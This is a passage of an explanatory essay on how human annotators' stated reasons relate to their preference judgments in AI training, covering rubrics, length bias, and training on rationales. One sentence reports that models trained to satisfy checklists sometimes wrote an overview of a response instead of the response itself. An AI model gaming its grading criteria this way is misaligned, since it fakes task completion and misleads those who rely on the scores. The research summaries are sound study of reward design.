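In the examples from Movva and colleagues, annotators mentioned formatting, though they might be expected to leave it out because layout seems a poor reason to call a text better. In the cycling route example, the annotator mentioned the list directly, and in the plot outline example, the annotator mentioned the outline's structure. Every feature matched at least 32 of the 5,000 reasons.

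That is a low minimum. The prose-or-list feature is active in about 16% of pairs, which would be about 800 of the 5,000. The useful figure would be the share of annotators who mention layout when one response is a list and the other is not. Even this would miss annotators who write "clear" when they mean the bullet points. Measuring how many choices depend on layout would take an experiment that varies only the layout.

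A reason can be more informative than a predictor, as in the case of sustainability. Responses that emphasised it lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the pairs and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response began with the environmental case for renting clothes. Another asked for help building a website and received advice on renewable energy for web hosting.

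A reward model trained only on these choices could learn to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it. Engineers could have avoided this if an annotator had written that the response ignored the question. "It ignored the question" and "it mentioned sustainability" can both be true of the same rejection, but engineers can use only the first to judge responses to a different prompt. Another annotator chose a restaurant in Barcelona partly for its sustainable ingredients, which were relevant to that request.

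### Comparing two responses or scoring one

What annotators mention also depends on how they give their verdict. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected feedback in two formats on responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. Some annotators ranked pairs, choosing the better response or calling the two equal. Others scored one response at a time from 1 to 7. Bansal and colleagues then compared the scores within each pair to see whether they agreed with the ranking.

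In a small part of the study, three annotators per task ranked or scored responses to 50 instructions and explained their judgments. Those who ranked two responses tended to write about the differences between them, while those who scored one wrote about its merits or faults.

One instruction asked for a question about how often an event happens, in this case a counter-attack by Dayak warriors in Borneo. Annotators who compared the two candidate questions argued over which fitted the source sentence better, and one said both were a bit unnatural. Annotators who scored each question on its own mostly said it was about frequency and followed the instructions. The question that won the comparison got the lower score, 6 against 7.

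In another example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, with strict rules on length and on how often to name the two people. Two of the three annotators who ranked the responses preferred the longer one, and one of them called the shorter one boring. The annotators who scored the longer response gave it an average of about 2 and listed the rules it had broken, while the shorter response got a 4.

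This could happen even if every annotator was sincere. A dull question may only seem dull next to a livelier one, and someone who sees a single response can only check it against the instructions. But the evidence is thin, because these are selected examples, and Bansal and colleagues didn't count how many explanations of each kind made comparisons. They say that annotators who ranked the responses in the peeling example preferred the longer one for its density, but none of the three explanations mentions density. In their abstract, they say that people score dense responses higher and look for accuracy when comparing, which is close to the opposite of what happened here.

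The best-known result from the study is that the two formats disagree about 60% of the time. Most of that disagreement involves ties.

| Result of scoring and ranking the same pair | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same response | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Only one gives a tie | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats favour opposite responses | 14.2% | 8.9% |

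For human annotators, scores and rankings directly contradicted each other in about one pair in seven. Different people did the scoring and the ranking, so some of the disagreement is not due to format. Bansal and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed with one another on rankings alone, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Under the same rule, agreement between scores and rankings would be 63.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure compares one person with the majority of three, while the second compares two groups of three. Still, it suggests that ordinary disagreement between annotators accounts for much of the 60%.

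GPT-3.5's results avoid this problem because one model did both tasks. But it scored most responses 5 or 6, which produces many ties. Bansal and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever its preference changed with the order of the responses. They found outright conflicts in less than a tenth of its pairs.

There is better evidence that the format matters from models trained on the feedback. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5's feedback to train one reward model on rankings and another on scores, and had each pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's responses, the ranking-trained model's picks raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model's by 5.3. When people scored the responses instead, the ranking-trained model lost its advantage, with a gain of 4.3 points compared with 5 for the score-trained model.

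### What annotators look at

A written reason describes what an annotator noticed, and researchers can partly check it by recording what she read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, so annotators had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. They had 300 people judge ten pairs each and logged how long each person spent on every word.

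Annotators reread something in 54% of trials. In 38.4% of trials they returned to the response they chose, and in 25.4% to the one they rejected. Among those who reread anything, 74% finished on their chosen response. De Langis and colleagues interpret this as a final check before submitting. An annotator who has already decided might also be looking for something to say in favour of her choice. The recordings don't show which of these she is doing, and she may be doing both.

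Annotators skipped an average of about 22 words in rejected responses and 16 in chosen ones, mostly near the end. A recording like this can rule out some reasons. If an annotator says she rejected a response because of a mistake in its last sentence, but never uncovered that sentence, the mistake can't have affected her choice. Confirming a reason this way is much harder. One annotator, judging ideas for flavouring beef patties, spent a long time on a remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and then chose the response that contained it. She may have found the remark funny, or she may have chosen the response in spite of it.

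The annotators in this study also gave reasons, but only by picking one of five options after choosing: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Their instructions were to choose the more helpful response, so the answer "more helpful" adds almost no information about why they chose it. Free descriptions of what they had noticed would have been easier to compare with the recordings. Petitmengin and colleagues suggested comparing such descriptions with eye movements.

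de Langis and colleagues also randomised which response appeared on the left and found no overall preference for either side, although opposite preferences may have cancelled out.

### Priorities stated in advance

Asking people what matters to them before they see any responses keeps them from making up reasons to fit a choice. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) first asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to rate the importance of eight qualities, such as factuality and creativity, from 0 to 100. Participants then talked with language models and scored up to four responses to their opening message. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), the scale ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numbers hidden so that they would not influence participants.

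Participants also reported how much each quality had mattered to their choices in the conversations. These reports did not correlate highly with the priorities they had stated beforehand. Kirk and colleagues offer several explanations. People may find it hard to state their preferences in the abstract, or may say what they think researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may never have raised a topic where it was relevant, may have found none of the responses safe, or may have enjoyed talking to a provocative model.

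This result compares one self-report with another, so it can't show which of them, if either, matches what the choices were actually based on. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) more directly relates the stated priorities to the scores participants gave. It covers 29,347 responses in 7,978 conversations and compares responses to the same message, so that differences between topics don't distort the results. In half of the conversations, the best and worst scores were at least 52 points apart, so participants clearly saw differences between the responses.

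But a priority can affect a score only if the responses differ in that respect. In PRISM, Movva and colleagues found that the strongest predictor was whether a response gave an informative answer of several sentences instead of a refusal or a brief acknowledgement, which was worth 44 points. The responses came from 21 models, and many differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. People who care most about creativity and people who care most about factuality will both prefer an answer to a refusal, so their choices will look alike even if they described their priorities accurately.

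Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a more basic objection in *Position*, arguing that annotators' verdicts often don't reflect genuine preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion and construct preferences on the spot from cues in the situation. An annotator who had no settled priority before the task could not have reported one, which is a reason not to treat the survey answers as fixed facts about people. The objection is weaker for reasons given after a choice, because someone who forms a preference while reading may still be able to describe its basis. The features also predict the verdicts in Community Alignment better than chance, so those verdicts aren't random.

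### When a reason matters in its own right

How much it matters whether an annotator's reason is faithful depends on why a company wants the annotator's judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: *extension*, *evidence* and *authority*.

In the extension role, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every response. The designers can overrule any verdict they disagree with, and they use the written reasons mainly to check whether annotators applied their standards. If an annotator cites the company's policy but chose the response for its bullet points, her reason will mislead the designers, who need to know about the bullet points.

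Evidence from annotators can give designers grounds to change their minds. When the evidence concerns a fact, an unfaithful reason may be just as useful as a faithful one. If an annotator says that a response gets the dose of a medicine wrong, a designer can check the correct dose whether the error or the layout decided the annotator's choice. The pathologists' reasons in ripple-down rules were useful in the same way.

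When the evidence concerns what a community prefers, by contrast, the annotator's own preference is part of what the designers want to learn, and they can't look it up elsewhere. For example, designers who misunderstand why people rejected the responses in the sustainability pairs will misjudge what the same people want in other conversations. Coyne argues that agreement between annotators is a sensible test of quality when there is a single right answer, but not when the aim is to record a range of views. The 18% who prefer paragraphs are making mistakes if the designers want lists and have told annotators so, but if the designers want to know what people like, those preferences are part of what they are trying to learn.

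In the authority role, annotators decide how the system should behave, somewhat like a small legislature, and their decision gives designers a reason to follow it even if they think it is wrong. Coyne thinks annotators can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population, and probably only if the designers agree to be bound by their decisions. PRISM's participants included census-representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom, which partly meets the first condition, but their participation doesn't commit any company to follow their choices.

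A stated reason matters most in its own right here. Suppose a representative group decides that a chatbot should not tell people how to vote because, it says, citizens should make up their own minds. That reason helps designers apply the decision to cases the group never saw, such as a request to rank the parties. It is also the position the group is prepared to defend in public. Evidence that the wording of the examples swayed some members might justify asking the group again, but it wouldn't entitle the designers to replace the stated reason with their own theory of why the members decided as they did.

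Movva and colleagues studied LMArena, a website where visitors vote on responses from competing models. Visitors tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of sexual or otherwise harmful text. The researchers reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Whether the reversal was justified depends on the visitors' role. It was a reasonable correction if they were standing in for the designers or providing evidence about which responses are safe, but it overrode their decisions if they had authority over how the models should behave.

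Coyne recommends splitting an annotation task into parts and deciding the annotators' role separately for each. The question should then fit the role. To answer "Which best fits company policy?", an annotator has to think as the designers would, but if she is asked whether the system should be able to produce a response at all, she can decide for herself. The same person would give different reasons about the same response depending on the question, and both reasons could be true.

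## Criteria written in advance: expert rubrics against expert comparisons

An annotator who writes her reason after choosing can fit it to her choice. A *rubric* is a list of criteria that experts write before anyone grades the answers, so they have to say what makes an answer good without knowing which one they will prefer. If a grader marks each criterion and a formula adds up the marks, we know what the total is based on. But the criteria may leave out something the experts would have valued if they had seen the answers.

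Doctors wrote such criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 set of 5,000 health conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The grading used 41,180 criteria, with a median of 12 per summary. About 85% were specific to one conversation, and the rest were shared across conversations. About 70% described content an answer should include, and the others described content it should avoid. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, checked each criterion in a separate request.

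### From criteria to a score

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula for scoring a response against a rubric. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The score is the sum of the weights of the criteria the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A negative result counts as zero.

Suppose a 60-year-old man writes that his chest hurts and the pain has spread to his left arm. The table shows an invented rubric and three responses.

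| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | +8 | met | | |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +4 | | met | met |
| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +3 | | met | met |
| Asks which medicines he takes | +3 | | met | met |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −6 | | | met |
| Total, out of 18 | | 8 | 10 | 4 |
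| Score | | 44% | 56% | 22% |

Response B beats response A even though it leaves out the advice that matters most. Easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one unless the critical one outweighs them all, which here would require a weight above 10. Another remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if a response meets every criterion in the group.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It generated 16 responses to each prompt, another model (the judge) scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely. One version combined the criteria using fixed weights, such as 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The second version worked better overall but is less transparent, because nobody can see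 how the judge combined the criteria.

On 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out from training, a model trained with doctors' rubrics scored 34.8%. One trained on a judge's scores without a rubric scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge also saw a reference answer. However, HealthBench grades with doctors' rubrics, which gives models trained on them an advantage. On a multiple-choice science test, Gunjal and colleagues' best relative gain over training on scores without a rubric was 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench. Bansal and colleagues' results also depended on how people judged the responses.

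The doctors' wording may not matter much for training. Rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers did about as well as the doctors' rubrics, with a score of 35.9%. Yet *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models fail to reproduce the detailed clinical criteria in human-written rubrics. A rubric can apparently be useful for training without containing the reasons a doctor would give. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), by contrast, reports that models trained on human-written rubrics often did better than those trained on model-written ones.

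A model can also satisfy the criteria without doing the task. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself.

### Fifty-one lawyers

None of these results show whether experts judge better with a rubric or by comparing two answers directly. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30 legal tasks from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. One task was to find the clauses in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

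The 51 graders were practising lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10). Eleven worked at two large American law firms, and the other 40 came through Snorkel AI, a data company.

To compare the methods, Yang and colleagues needed outputs whose quality did not depend on either method. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, do each task at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt set the level for six qualities at once, including precision, completeness and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the resulting variation realistic. The researchers avoided making the levels so easy to tell apart that the test would be trivial for people comparing outputs.

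For each task, a lawyer received one output from each of the three levels. She either scored them all with the rubric or compared them in pairs, then switched methods for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Rubric scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments that favoured the higher level (rubric ties count as half) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Tasks in which the pooled judgments put excellent above intermediate | 57% | 97% |
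| Average rank correlation between the pooled and intended orders | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The gap between the methods was 12.7 percentage points for individual judgments, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6. The correlations make the gap look much larger because they pool many lawyers' judgments. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison independently had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority would favour it about 93% of the time. A correlation of 0.908 is therefore possible even if individual lawyers disagree with the intended order a third of the time.

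Pooling helps much less if the criteria do not measure what separates the outputs. Yang and colleagues found that outputs from different quality levels received the same mark on an individual criterion about three quarters of the time. When an excellent output was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent one got more points in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. Even so, 80% of a sample of 84 criteria corresponded to one of the six qualities in the prompt, mostly completeness.

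The rubrics may have been too coarse to detect real differences. Or the intermediate outputs may already have contained most of what a lawyer needs, and the excellent ones only elaborated on it. The researchers asked Claude to write excellent outputs, but one lawyer's review cannot establish that every such output was better. A different set of rubrics might also have done better.

### When the better answer is shorter

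The higher-level output was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. The lawyers chose it less often than that, so they were not simply choosing the longer output. But length could still have influenced them, so Yang and colleagues asked 12 of them to judge some pairs again with the lengths reversed.

They kept the excellent output and had Claude write a longer version of the weaker one. For example, if the excellent output had 1,500 words and the weaker one had 900, the new version would have about 2,100, so the excellent output would be 600 words shorter instead of 600 words longer. Over 300 repeated judgments, the share that favoured the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

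Yang and colleagues use a simple model to interpret this. Let *L* be the effect of being longer and *Q* the effect of everything else, in percentage points. Then

50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3 before the reversal, and 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7 after it.

Solving these gives *L* = 13.3 and *Q* = 7.0. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it was associated with length. The confidence interval is wide, at roughly 44% to 94%.

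With length balanced, the model predicts that lawyers would favour the excellent output 57.0% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubric scores, but the comparison is not fair to either method. The 57.0% comes from a selected set of pairs, and nobody has used the rubrics to score the lengthened outputs. Length may also raise rubric scores, since a longer answer can meet more criteria.

The calculation assumes that the new version differs from the old one only in length. Claude may have used the extra 1,200 words to discuss an exception that the first version missed, in which case some lawyers were right to change their minds. Or it may have added padding that looked thorough. A lawyer could prefer the longer memo in either case, and would be unlikely to give its length as her reason. Comparisons may therefore reflect qualities missing from the criteria, such as persuasive force, or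 preferences that no expert would defend.

The lawyers' speed suggests that they did not always read closely. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 480 words in 1.92 minutes, but in half of the pairs one output was longer than the other by nearly 600 words or more. Each output appeared in two comparisons, so the lawyer did not have to read it afresh both times, but she probably still skimmed. Yang and colleagues also suggest that shortcuts, such as favouring longer outputs, may partly explain the time saved.

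Lawyers with at least 20 years of experience favoured the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons, while those with four to seven years did so in 74.3%. This is weak evidence against the view that comparisons mainly drew on expertise that is hard to put into words, because the most experienced lawyers should then have gained most from them. The more experienced group had only seven lawyers, and they may have been less impressed by length or may have disagreed that the "excellent" outputs were better.

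Eight language models also recovered the intended order better by comparing outputs than by using rubrics. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did worse with rubrics largely because of the penalties for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. As the intended level rose, the average positive points rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but the deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0. Removing the deductions increased the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4's rubric scores put excellent above intermediate from 37% to 83%, but made little difference to the lawyers' scores. If the longer outputs did contain more errors, the deductions were correct, even though the study counts them as a failure to recover quality.

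### Analysing reasons for liking jam

Asking for reasons first may also change the judgment. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, about half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their major.

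The experts' ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of students who had not analysed the jams, but at only 0.11 with those of students who had. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler propose a different explanation for each task: analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use, and evaluating many attributes can make their judgments more moderate, so that the options seem more alike. Rubric grading is closer to evaluating many attributes. It may have hidden differences that the lawyers would have noticed by comparing outputs, though the tied marks could also be accurate.

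The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that the students' reasons in the jam study closely matched their own ratings, so the study does not show that they gave false reasons. A student who praised a jam's fruitiness, for example, tended to rate it highly. Her reason may have been faithful because writing it helped determine her rating, as Mercier and Sperber's theory allows, even if the rating moved away from the experts'.

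The students may also have adjusted their ratings to look consistent. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel reduce this pressure in a classroom version of the experiment by discarding the written reasons and having a different experimenter collect anonymous ratings. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may also have relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version with only five participants, students explained each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings agreed better with the experts'.

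Direct replications of the jam study, successful or failed, are hard to find. Halberstadt and Levine (1999) and Johnson and Raab (2003) also found less agreement with expert opinion after deliberation, but they studied different tasks. An experiment with almost 400 participants found no support for a related claim, that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. That experiment does not refute Wilson and Schooler, because it tested distraction rather than stated reasons, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a result from 49 students.

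Agreement with experts is also a questionable standard for taste, because someone can reasonably like a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a changed attitude is not necessarily worse and may be better informed. But they found that people who had analysed their reasons were later less satisfied with their choices, which is better evidence of harm because it does not depend on experts' tastes.

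It is unclear how much of this applies to professionals. Lawyers and doctors have a vocabulary for their work that students lack for jam, and the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* applied other people's criteria instead of inventing their own. An annotation company could test the effect by asking a random half of its annotators to write reasons before choosing and the other half to write them afterwards. If the verdicts differed, the company would need an independent measure of quality to tell which were better.

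### Criteria that other people can dispute

A rubric gives people something specific to argue about. A doctor who objects to the scores in the chest-pain example can propose raising the weight from 8 to 12. If she knew only that most of her colleagues preferred response B, she would have to guess what to change. A rubric also limits the grader's freedom to recite official criteria and decide on other grounds, as some magistrates may have done, but a grader who likes an answer overall may still mark its individual criteria generously.

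A written criterion also doesn't guarantee that graders will apply it in the same way. *ClinConsensus* (2026) had two groups of doctors apply the same criteria to 2,750 answers from 11 models. Their agreement was substantial overall but varied by model. It was low in about 6% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in about 28% for two others.

Rubrics also help language models judge answers. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made an altered version of each, and had models score both. Judges of every size favoured the approved answer more reliably when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural responses sound in 47 languages, found that rubrics improved models' judgments of single responses but added only about one percentage point when the models compared two. Seeing a second response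 seems to help the judge in much the same way as a rubric.

Most studies that favour rubrics compare scoring with a rubric to scoring without one, so they don't test whether rubrics work better than choosing between two answers, which is the comparison Yang and colleagues make. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* is an exception. Yang and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on rubrics can work better than training on preferences for following instructions. Instructions often state what the user wants, which makes the criteria easier to write than those for a persuasive legal brief.

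Experts can also compare answers first and write criteria afterwards. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three doctors choose between two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the questions. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, then read both answers and the majority choice and drafted a rubric. One doctor suggested corrections and another checked them, repeating this until they agreed. Training a small model on the results raised its score on HealthBench's hardest questions from 5.2% to 22.9%.

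This resembles the way pathologists write ripple-down rules, because the experts can see the difference that a criterion has to explain. But GPT-5.1 drafted the criteria to fit a choice the doctors had already made, and nobody asked the doctors for their own reasons first. If the doctors had preferred an answer for its length, GPT-5.1 could have written a criterion about completeness instead, and the reviewers might not have objected. The process took 632 hours of doctors' time, or a little over five minutes per question. If that includes the three votes and both reviews, each doctor spent only about a minute on each question.

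## Training models on people's reasons

In *ClinAlign*, GPT-5.1 wrote criteria to fit choices that doctors had already made, and a small model trained on those criteria still improved. Reasons may therefore help train a model even if they do not describe how anyone decided. *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) gave an early demonstration of this with 2,000 film reviews.

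Each review already had a label, positive or negative, based on the reviewer's own rating. Under the guidelines, annotators had to "justify" the label by highlighting words that would tell someone to see the film or avoid it. One of the researchers did this for 1,800 reviews, marking an average of eight or nine phrases in each. Because the annotator was given the label, the highlights cannot show how the annotator reached it.

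The researchers used a simple classifier that gives every word a weight and classifies a review as positive if the weights of its words add up to more than zero. Suppose one positive review reads "I saw it on Friday and the romance was enchanting", and neither "Friday" nor "enchanting" appears in any other review. Ordinary training can't determine which of the two words indicates that the review is positive.

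The annotator highlights "the romance was enchanting". Zaidan and colleagues make a copy of the review without that phrase and train the classifier to score the original higher than the copy by a set margin. The table compares three sets of weights, assuming all other words have a weight of zero.

| Weight of "Friday" | Weight of "enchanting" | Score of original | Score of copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
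| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three sets classify the review correctly, but only the last has a margin of 1. The classifier is allowed to miss the margin, with a penalty, so one careless highlight does not ruin the classifier.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on 200 other reviews from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Highlighting took most annotators about twice as long as labelling alone, though one needed more than four times as long. The extra time was probably worth it, because 800 highlighted reviews gave 89.3% accuracy, slightly better than 1,600 without highlights.

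### Why the highlights helped

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, say that annotators have some introspective knowledge of how they classify, but their method doesn't depend on this. It assumes that annotators tend to highlight words to which a very good classifier would give large weights. If "enchanting" is a reliable sign of a positive review, highlighting it helps train the model whether or not the word influenced the annotator.

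A classifier can learn from an annotator's highlights even if the annotator gets the label wrong. Zaidan and Eisner point out that two people may disagree about whether a mixed review is positive overall, while one correctly marks the praise and the other the complaints.

They also fitted a model of each annotator's highlighting style, such as how long the phrases were and whether they ended at a full stop. The classifier can then attribute some highlighted words solely to the annotator's habit of marking whole phrases. With 100 reviews from each of four annotators, the highlights raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The gain was usually smaller when the researchers used one annotator's style to interpret another's highlights, although one point is only two of the 200 test reviews.

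*Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that highlights produced by software were as helpful as human ones, even though they did not come from any annotator's decision. This agrees with the study of ripple-down rules, in which simulated experts' reasons had to be relevant to be useful.

### The same label for different reasons

Annotators can also write their reasons in full sentences, as they often do in *natural language inference*. In this task, the annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first shows that the second is true (entailment), shows that it is false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In one widely used dataset, e-SNLI, people explained labels already assigned. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two other datasets, LiveNLI and VariErr, in which the same person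 chose the label and explained it. The researchers sorted the explanations into eight kinds.

According to the first sentence of one pair from LiveNLI, an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency and about what evidence would support or contradict them. According to the second, the hunches weren't realistic. Four annotators, identified only by codes, responded as follows.

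| Annotator | Label | Explanation, shortened | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Neutral | Nothing shows whether the hunches were realistic | Not mentioned |
| w4 | Contradiction | Someone planning to write about a topic probably knows enough to have fairly realistic hunches | Inference from general knowledge |
| w7 | Contradiction | The author gave evidence for the hunches | Inference from general knowledge |
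| w8 | Contradiction | Nothing says that the hunches were unrealistic | Not mentioned |

w4 and w8 chose the same label for different reasons, while w1 and w8 gave almost the same reason for different labels. w8 seems to treat an unsupported claim as a false one. If so, clearer instructions might change w8's label but not w4's, and nobody could tell this from the labels alone. w7 appears to have misread the first sentence, which doesn't say that the author gave any evidence. That explanation could still be faithful, because a misreading can decide a label.

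This pair is not unusual. When all four annotators agreed on a label, two explanations of the same pair were of different kinds 38% of the time in LiveNLI and 24% in VariErr. The categories may exaggerate some of the differences. For a pair about whether something "magnified" is also "amplified", Hong and colleagues put "both words mean the same" in one category and "magnification is a form of amplification" in another.

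Annotators also differed in the kinds of reason they usually gave. w4 drew on general knowledge in 54% of explanations, compared with 16% to 26% for the other three. In another pair, the first sentence gives an official's phone number and the second gives a different one. w1 and w8 noted that the numbers differed. w4 considered that the official might have several numbers, but thought the one listed was probably the only one.

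*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested how stable such habits are in VariErr's four annotators. The researchers turned each label and explanation into an embedding and removed much of what came from the sentences being labelled. A classifier then identified the annotator from one embedding 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged 50 embeddings from the same annotator, because the annotator's habits remained while the sentences' topics largely cancelled out.

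### A habit of deciding or a habit of explaining

A stable habit could mean that w4 really decides by thinking about what is likely in the world, or that w4 decides much as everyone else does and then explains the result in a favourite way. The magistrates who listed the factors in the Bail Act may also have had very stable habits of explanation.

The annotators' labels don't establish whether their explanations give their actual reasons. Someone who fills gaps with general knowledge should rarely answer "neutral", and w4 did so only 26% of the time, compared with 52% for w7. But w8 answered "neutral" only 28% of the time and seldom mentioned general knowledge. An explanation also has to fit its label, so the two would be related even if every annotator chose the label first and made up the reason afterwards.

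The classifier's success is no better evidence of how people decide. Chen and colleagues found that it still identified annotators almost perfectly after they removed whatever could be predicted from measurable features of style, such as length. But they interpret the signal as a mixture of how annotators frame the problem and how they write. The embeddings also included the labels, so a tendency to choose "neutral" would have helped the classifier identify an annotator.

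Another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that a model can learn how an annotator explains partly separately from how they choose labels. They trained small language models to imitate each annotator's labels and explanations. They then trained the models further on pairs of responses to the same sentences, teaching them to prefer the target annotator's response to one from somebody else who had chosen the same label. Qwen3-4B became slightly better at explaining like the target annotator, with the classifier's average confidence in the right annotator rising from 84.5% to 86.7%. Its agreement with the annotator's labels fell slightly, from 63.8% to 62.7%. The lack of improvement in its labels is unsurprising, since the extra training contrasted only responses with the same label.

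Changing the sentences would be a more direct test. Suppose we added to the first sentence in the phone-number pair that the official works from two offices. If w4's label depends on the official having only one number, w4 should move towards "neutral". An annotator who only compares the digits should still answer "contradiction".

### Adding reasons to preference pairs

A preference pair doesn't show which difference between the responses mattered to the annotator. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, tried to supply this information with reasons written by a language model. They gave the model the prompt, both responses and the verdict, and had it explain why the winner was better.

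They built on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the reward-model formula, but a response's score depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it than a frozen copy from before the training. Just and colleagues added a second goal, so that training maximises

log(predicted chance of the recorded choice) + γ × log(probability of the written reason)

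where γ sets how much the reason counts. The model calculates the second probability after being told which response won, so it practises explaining a verdict it already knows.

Even so, Just and colleagues report that the added reasons let a model match ordinary DPO with as little as a third of the data. With the same amount of data, the reasons added 8–9% to the trained model's win rate against the model before preference training. Reasons from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer were good enough to help.

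The model that wrote these reasons had only the annotator's verdict, so the reasons can't contain anything else about the annotator's thinking, though they can draw on what the model has learned about good responses in general. They are helpful when the model correctly identifies the difference that mattered to the annotator, and risky when it doesn't. Just and colleagues found that when the reasons mentioned conciseness, the trained model's responses became much shorter. If the annotator had in fact chosen a short response for its friendly tone, the invented reason would have trained the model to be brief rather than friendly.

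More recent work uses reasons written by people to train *generative reward models*, which write a critique of two responses before choosing one. Engineers usually reward such a model when its choice matches the recorded verdict. But a model that guesses will match the verdict half the time, and training will then reinforce whatever critique it wrote.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reward the model for writing critiques similar to human ones, as well as for reaching the right verdict. Human critiques are slow to collect, so a second model learns from them to predict this reward for pairs of responses that have only a verdict. The resulting reward models consistently outperformed ones that learned from verdicts alone. *EnGRICH* (2026) extends the idea by turning human critiques into criteria that can be reused on other pairs, and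 reports consistent improvements on seven benchmarks. A language model, Qwen3.7-Max, wrote the reference criteria from the main points of the human critiques, so they are a model's version of people's reasons.

If adding human critiques to the training data gives better results than training on verdicts alone, the critiques are useful, but they may not give the annotators' actual reasons. If annotators prefer longer responses but cite accuracy, a reward model trained on their verdicts and critiques could learn to do the same. The critiques might instead correct the bias, because the model writes its critique before it chooses, and writing about accuracy may steer it towards the accurate response. Engineers could find out which happened by testing the model on pairs in which the longer response is less accurate.

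### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Companies often have good answers to difficult questions but no record of the reasoning behind them. A common solution is to show a language model the question and the answer and have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. Another model, the *student*, then trains on this reasoning.

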